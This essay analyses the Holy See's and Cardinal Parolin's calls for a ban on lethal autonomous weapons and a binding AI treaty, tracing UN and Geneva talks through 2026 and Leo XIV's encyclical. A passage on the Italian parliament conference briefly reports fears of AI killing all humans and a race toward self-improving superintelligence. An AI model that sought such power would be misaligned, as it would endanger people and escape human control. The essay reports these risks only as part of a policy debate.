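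On 26 August he also drew on the G7 address, using its line about machines taking life. According to Catholic News Agency, he asked for a "solid legally binding instrument" and, until states had one, an immediate moratorium on "development and use". He also found it distressing that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for new weapons. This is a good reason to include development in the moratorium, since an army that tests a weapon in combat is developing and using it at the same time.

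In October the Holy See's delegation in New York asked states to refrain from developing the weapons until they had a treaty. It called them a violation of "public conscience", a term from an old clause in the laws of war that protects people even where no treaty covers a new weapon. Jennifer Peltz of the Associated Press had reported in the National Catholic Reporter (2023) that Guterres wanted to ban weapons that work without human control and do not comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. When the delegation quoted his request, it included the condition about control but left out the one about the law. Under both conditions, a weapon that selected its own targets but complied with the law would remain legal. The first condition alone would ban that weapon too, as Francis's argument requires.

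In May 2025, the Holy See (2025) again backed a prohibition by 2026, in a statement on the protection of civilians. That September, in the Security Council, the Holy See (2025) asked for a moratorium on development "or" use and said that technology which replaces human judgment over life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries". It cited *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican doctrinal document on AI from January 2025, for the point about moral judgment. The Geneva ambassador had used the same wording in 2021, and it had appeared in a papal message before *Antiqua et nova*.

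In October 2025, Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, the observer in New York, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that weapons without meaningful human control break "every legal, security, humanitarian and, above all, ethical boundary" (Caccia, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*). He made the firmest request of the series, urging all states to support a binding prohibition by 2026 on both the development and use of such weapons. He went further on development than either Francis or Parolin had in 2024.

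### What states have done

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The Holy See has been a full party since July 1997. It is only an observer at the UN, but in the convention's meetings it has the same standing as Russia or the United States.

That standing lets the Holy See block a bad text but not force through a good one, because the parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one of them can stop a decision. In December 2021, after eight years of talks, the parties agreed only to keep talking, Cyprus Mail (2021) reported.

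Supporters of a treaty therefore opened a second route through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) describes a resolution of 2 December 2024 that set up informal talks in New York, and Human Rights Watch (2025) counted 96 countries at the meeting the following May. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at 130. That figure covers states that want an instrument "prohibiting or regulating" the weapons, so not all 130 governments necessarily support the Pope's ban. They are also not the same states as the 128 parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count halfway through the November 2026 conference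 in Geneva.

The experts in Geneva finished three years of work early on 5 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that the 128 countries had agreed on a definition of the weapons, which earlier talks had lacked. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down", but noted record support for negotiations. In October an Irish-led group of 50 states, including Italy, France and Germany, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that the group wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year.

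The Holy See submitted a position paper to the conference, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The paper connects requests that Parolin had made separately. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the paper asks for a moratorium, a binding treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets.

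The conference ended in the early morning of 21 November with much less. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed during the last night. Under the draft at about two o'clock, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold judges the result empty, as one would expect from someone who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports the word "elaborate", a 2028 target and no commitment to binding rules.

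ABC News quotes a more hopeful verdict from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" while granting that it could also be viewed less favorably. States have two years to draw up rules, and the legal force of the result is undecided. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, since either can veto a later move to binding rules. The mandate to draw up rules is progress compared with 2021, when the parties promised only further discussion, but it falls far short of what the Holy See had asked for. States agreed on no moratorium, left open whether there will be a treaty, and removed the wording that might have allowed them to discuss a ban. They also missed the 2026 deadline that Caccia had endorsed.

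### The case against a ban, and the Holy See's answer

Governments that resist a binding ban have three serious arguments. The first is that existing law is enough. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely prefers each state to impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Whatever the weapon, that law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm compared with the military gain.

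The Holy See agrees that the law applies, as Gallagher said in 2023, but replies that a person has to apply it. Deciding whether harm is excessive requires judgment, and Balestrero denies that a machine can judge or be held accountable. An American official could answer that the commander judges before launching the weapon. This is plausible for an attack lasting minutes on a known position, but much less so for a weapon that searches a wide area for days, because the commander cannot know who will be there when it strikes. Human Rights Watch (2024) says that autonomous weapons have existed for years with limits on their targets, area and operating time, but that advances in AI are removing those limits.

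Parolin's General Assembly speech also gives a reason to doubt that national controls will work. He says that states increasingly violate the Geneva Conventions, 75 years after they were agreed. But these violations are also a reason to doubt that a ban would work, since governments that ignore the old rules might ignore new ones.

Peltz also reported the worry that a ban would restrain a country while hostile states or armed groups built the weapons anyway. Parolin answers that peace is "indivisible". He calls it "fallacious and self-defeating" to think that one group's security has nothing to do with everyone else's, and he says that respecting disarmament agreements is a source of strength because it builds trust. He is speaking mainly of nuclear weapons, but the reasoning applies to any arms race. If each side builds autonomous weapons because the other might, both spend heavily without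 becoming safer.

This explains why states would gain from an agreement that everybody kept, but not what a government should do about a neighbour that cheats. Cheating would be easy, because the difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may be a software setting. Parolin himself describes a lack of trust between states and mentions more than 450 armed groups. These groups would sign no treaty, although a ban could make it harder for them to buy the weapons from states that had signed. Fear of a neighbour can also lead states to abandon a ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty, long a model for campaigners, because of the threat from Russia.

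It is still difficult to decide which weapons a ban should cover. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, and few people want to ban those. The Holy See's 2026 paper sensibly aims the ban at weapons that select people as targets. But this is narrower than Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, because a weapon that selects a tank also kills the crew inside. To follow his statement, the treaty would also have to require a person to decide on attacks against crewed vehicles, and armies would resist that far more than a ban on machines that hunt individual soldiers.

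The Holy See should also be cautious about arguing for a ban on the grounds that autonomous weapons make war colder or easier to start. Francis wrote that fighting at a distance makes war colder, and Human Rights Watch lists a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply almost as well to drones with a human pilot, which the Holy See has not asked states to ban. Its request depends on the claim that only a person may decide to kill, which distinguishes autonomous weapons from piloted drones.

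Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to negotiate it outside the convention. Most states took a similar route in 2017, when they negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly. The Holy See was among the first to ratify it, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would bind its members and might shame some other states, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

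## Parolin on AI under Pope Leo XIV, and the request for an AI treaty

Francis died on 21 April 2025, and under Church law Parolin's post lapsed with the Pope's death. The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May, and the new Pope asked Parolin to carry on. Leo soon said he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI was bringing another one. Parolin has since asked for governance, cooperation and common rules on AI, but apparently not for the binding treaty that Francis wanted.

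### Messages he signed for the Pope

Popes send far more greetings than they could write themselves, and the Secretary of State signs many of them. These messages state the Holy See's position, and Parolin's office presumably helps draft them, but they are poor evidence of his own views. Two went to AI for Good, a yearly summit in Geneva run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

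In *Message of the Holy Father*, written on Leo's behalf in July 2025, Parolin (2025) asked for "regulatory frameworks centered on the human person" and encouraged the participants to establish "a coordinated local and global governance of AI". Governance can include a treaty, but also technical standards or regular meetings between regulators. Francis had used the word "binding" to exclude such substitutes.

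The message keeps the G7 address's contrast between a machine's technical choices and human moral judgment, but does not apply it to weapons. It mentions armies only in a list of areas that AI is transforming. The message is more definite about responsibility than Parolin was in New York in 2024, when he left the question open. It says responsibility begins with those who "develop, manage and oversee" AI systems and is shared by users, but it does not settle how to divide the blame when a system harms someone.

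Parolin also congratulated the ITU on its 160th anniversary. Twenty European states founded it by treaty in 1865 because their different equipment and tariffs made it hard to send telegrams between countries. The founding treaty was a good precedent for a treaty on a new technology, but Parolin did not cite it as one.

The message of July 2026 contains no request to governments. Parolin (2026), in *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, introduced a video about the Pope's new encyclical and described the people Leo had listened to before writing it. His footnote cites Leo's address at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical in May, in which Leo spoke of "increasingly autonomous weapons systems practically beyond any human reach", and of algorithms that can keep people from health care and jobs because of prejudiced data. The July message refers instead to "potential misuses of algorithms"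 and "the loss of human agency in critical areas". Leaving out weapons at a civilian telecommunications summit is understandable, especially as states discuss them elsewhere in Geneva. The rewording about algorithms is harder to excuse, since "potential" suggests that nobody has been harmed yet.

Parolin also wrote in Leo's name to the president of Chile's bishops' conference. Catholic Culture reported the message under the headline *Papal message encourages wise, responsible reflection on AI*.

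### The question about extinction

Parolin asked whether human beings would one day cause "their own extinction" by creating artificial forms of life, according to UGCC's *Cardinal Parolin* (2025), a Vatican News report that the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church republished on 13 November 2025. He raised the question in a message of his own to a Rome conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI, which Telefono Azzurro, an Italian children's helpline, organised with a research foundation.

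The report calls this a warning, but Parolin phrased it as a question and gave the start of a "new era" as the other possibility. He did not explain what he meant by artificial forms of life. He then asked whether people would "degenerate into mere simulations that no longer recognise human dignity", which suggests he was at least as worried about people losing their humanity as about machines killing them.

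Parolin's proposals fit the second worry better. He wanted experts from different disciplines and cultures to weigh the opportunities and risks and draw conclusions for politics, legislation, education and social services. Someone who thought a technology might literally end the human race would presumably ask governments to stop building it. Although his language had changed since June 2024, when he recommended a middle course between apocalyptic scenarios and faith in technology, his practical advice had hardly changed.

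He ended by quoting Francis's remark at a 2017 congress on children online: "We have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology". Francis had first written this in his 2015 encyclical on the environment. The line supports regulation in general, but it predates both of his 2024 texts and contains neither of the requests he made in them.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum* on the condition of workers. Its subtitle is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical ranks well above a peace message or a summit speech as Church teaching. Two cardinals presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in the Vatican on 25 May, with Parolin as moderator, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to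 be disarmed* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the invited speakers.

In section 4 of the encyclical, Leo writes that new technologies are not yet fully predictable, so their long-term effects on human dignity and the common good are hard to assess. In section 104 he argues that people must ask not only whether they use a system for good or bad ends, but also "how that system is designed" and what view of human beings its data and models contain. This argument is very close to Francis's algor-ethics.

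A medical case shows why he is right to look at design. American hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care, and its designers had it predict how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. That choice led the program to underestimate the needs of Black patients, because hospitals had spent less on them than on other patients who were equally ill.

The encyclical's best-known idea is that AI needs to be "disarmed". In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) explained that disarming AI means freeing it "from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". This definition covers employers' hiring software as well as drones. He said he chose such a strong word deliberately, to attract attention and awaken consciences. He had spoken of an "unarmed and disarming" peace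 in his first words as Pope.

Leo compared this to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The comparison supports his claim that a great technical power needs "public control", but is otherwise loose. Governments disarm by counting warheads and dismantling them under agreed rules, often with inspectors present. A "logic" cannot be counted, so a government told to disarm its AI would not know when it had finished. For autonomous weapons, it is possible to work out roughly what disarming would require, and Holy See diplomats have done so in detail. For software that handles benefits or job applications, calling for disarmament expresses disapproval of certain uses, but others must write the rules. Leo admits that the Church does not "possess technical answers". He wants people to build as well as disarm, and uses the biblical story of Nehemiah, who gathered a discouraged people to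 repair the walls of Jerusalem.

Arocho Esteves reported in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a call for moral wisdom in the age of AI* that Parolin opened the presentation with a short speech placing the encyclical in the Church's social tradition. In *Discorso di apertura*, Parolin (2026) also said that in 1891 the Church could not always speak directly with the businessmen and politicians who were changing society, whereas now it is already in conversation with governments, companies and research centres. He expects this to make its contribution more concrete. It may, though a Church that depends on companies to explain their products could also become slower to criticise them. Parolin says the Church takes part "with confidence and freedom".

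He then cited the theologian Romano Guardini, whom he had also quoted in June 2024, on the idea that people need more maturity as they gain more power. He added that power now accumulates so fast that institutions, and even individual conscience, may become unable to direct it. He called this gap between technical power and moral wisdom perhaps the deepest challenge in the encyclical.

A treaty is one way of strengthening institutions, but neither Parolin nor Leo mentioned a treaty or Francis in his speech that day. These omissions may not mean much, because a moderator's welcome is not the usual place for diplomatic proposals. But the event was the Vatican's most prominent on AI since the G7 summit, and ambassadors were in the audience.

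### Oria and the Italian parliament

Parolin spoke much less formally to reporters in Oria, a town in Apulia, on 30 August 2026. "I'm not a technologist," he said, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Parolin*, adding that he had discovered AI only recently and had been astounded to talk to "this anonymous person who seems like a real person". The remark is surprising because he had lectured on four kinds of AI two years earlier. He probably meant that he had only recently tried a chatbot himself, and aides may have written much of the lecture.

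Parolin considers AI good in itself but "ambivalent", and gave the example of summarising documents that would take months to read. He complained that people too often use such inventions "merely to make more money". In September 2024 he had connected this worry to a few corporations gathering data and talent. At Oria he made only the moral criticism and did not say what governments should do.

Parolin was more political at a conference on faith, reason and AI at the Italian parliament on 16 September. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had recently called for slower AI development. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* recounts that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, accusing companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the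 danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Parolin did not endorse any such number. He said he hoped that "ethical reasoning" was behind the industry's calls for regulation, which sounds slightly wary, and with reason, since a company's leaders can sincerely fear their product and also see that costly rules would hurt smaller competitors. Parolin asked those involved to "stop and genuinely reflect" on the consequences of AI. He was most likely asking them to think, not calling for a moratorium, since he said nothing about halting work.

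Parolin praised Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, for urging states and supranational organisations to take responsibility for regulating new technologies. He said AI is a "global phenomenon" that requires "everyone's participation". He worried that some countries, which he did not name, "want to go it alone", and called for common rules that can "genuinely govern this phenomenon" because the future of humanity was at stake. *Cardeal Parolin alerta sobre ameaças da inteligência artificial* (Adibuah, 2026) also reported his appeal for international cooperation, under a headline in which he calls AI all head and no heart. Parolin said he does not use AI to write his homilies.

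This is the firmest position on general AI rules that Parolin has taken under Leo. In June 2024 he had asked for at least a voluntary code, and rules that "genuinely govern" must be more than that. But he did not repeat his statement at the General Assembly in September 2024 that the rules should be legally binding, and he was speaking at a conference, not negotiating with governments.

### The treaty that already exists

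The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024, before Francis spoke at the G7. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature that September, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. Signing only signals intent, and a state takes on the treaty's duties by ratifying it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, and it still did not have them a year after opening for signature.

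The Holy See was entitled to sign because it is an observer at the Council of Europe and took part in the negotiations, but it was not among the first signatories. This was a little awkward, since the pope had asked all nations for a binding treaty a few months before. However, its signature would have been mostly symbolic because Vatican City has hardly any AI industry to regulate.

States that join the convention promise to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They have to assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Francis could have agreed with the convention's principles, which begin with human dignity, but it covers much less than he asked for. He wanted a treaty on both the development and the use of AI "in its many forms", whereas the convention leaves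 out national defence and largely exempts research and development on systems not yet in use. States may apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or use other measures. Countries outside Europe can join, but joining is voluntary.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations has started with science and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy. Governments and others can use the dialogue to compare approaches, but it is not a treaty negotiation. Both cover only civilian AI, so the UN has separated the civilian and military rules that Parolin wanted in one framework in 2024.

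On 19 June 2026 the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed delegations in New York. The Holy See (2026) welcomed the panel's work and hoped that its first annual report, due at the Geneva dialogue the following month, would inform governments "at a critical moment". Its delegation called careful assessment "an act of responsibility" and not an obstacle to progress, and quoted both encyclical passages on prediction and design. It also said that technology was increasingly outpacing national and international norms.

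The delegation promised to keep "engaging constructively in international efforts" but did not ask for a treaty to close that gap. This may have been courtesy toward two guests who had come to talk about evidence, or it may have been sensible tactics. A shared account of the dangers makes it harder for a government to refuse negotiations by disputing the facts. The UN's scientific panel on climate change published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later. But the AI dialogue has no mandate to write a treaty, whereas the climate negotiators had a clear one.

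### Whether a worldwide technology needs a worldwide treaty

The United States government has opposed this approach. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. In September 2025, two months after Parolin signed a message asking for "global governance", White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

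A serious argument supports these objections. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable systems. A treaty would mainly restrain those who are behind unless both countries joined, and then each would have to trust the other even though cheating is easy to hide. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant and measure what it produces. They can also find a large data centre by the electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving an online shop. A trained model is also easy to hide, because a copy fits on a few disks.

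American officials also distrust other governments that would join a treaty. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and a government that censors its citizens could use global rules on "harmful" AI to justify that censorship. The Holy See ought to understand this concern, because it entered reservations to the UN pact at the 2024 summit for fear of what other states would read into words such as "gender". States that broadly agree on "human dignity" could likewise quarrel over what it means.

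Speed is another problem. Diplomats take years to write a treaty and parliaments take more years to ratify it, while developers release new models every few months. A list of forbidden systems could be out of date before it took effect. But a treaty can include a way to update its rules. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds every member without new ratifications. An AI treaty could set its aims permanently and let a technical body revise the thresholds, though a government that fears centralised control would probably object to that arrangement.

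Parolin replies that AI crosses borders, so the rules must too. This is convincing for some dangers. If one country permits a model that helps terrorists make a virus, people everywhere are at risk, however strict their own laws are. Competition between countries creates a similar problem, because even a government that would prefer to be careful may drop a sensible safety rule if it expects developers to move abroad.

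The argument from borders is weaker for problems confined to one country. A state can stop its own hospitals or courts from using a biased program without other states' permission. Many of the harms that Francis and Leo describe are of this kind, so the argument supports a narrower treaty than one on AI "in its many forms". Compliance with a narrow treaty, such as one covering the most dangerous models and the large data centres that train them, would also be easier to check.

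The telegraph treaty of 1865 only partly supports Parolin's case. Every member wanted its messages to get through, so each had a reason to follow the rules without being checked. A treaty restricting powerful AI would require the leading countries to give up an advantage, and they will want proof that their rivals are doing the same. Parolin is right that such a treaty needs everyone to take part, but he has not said what would persuade the United States or China to negotiate.
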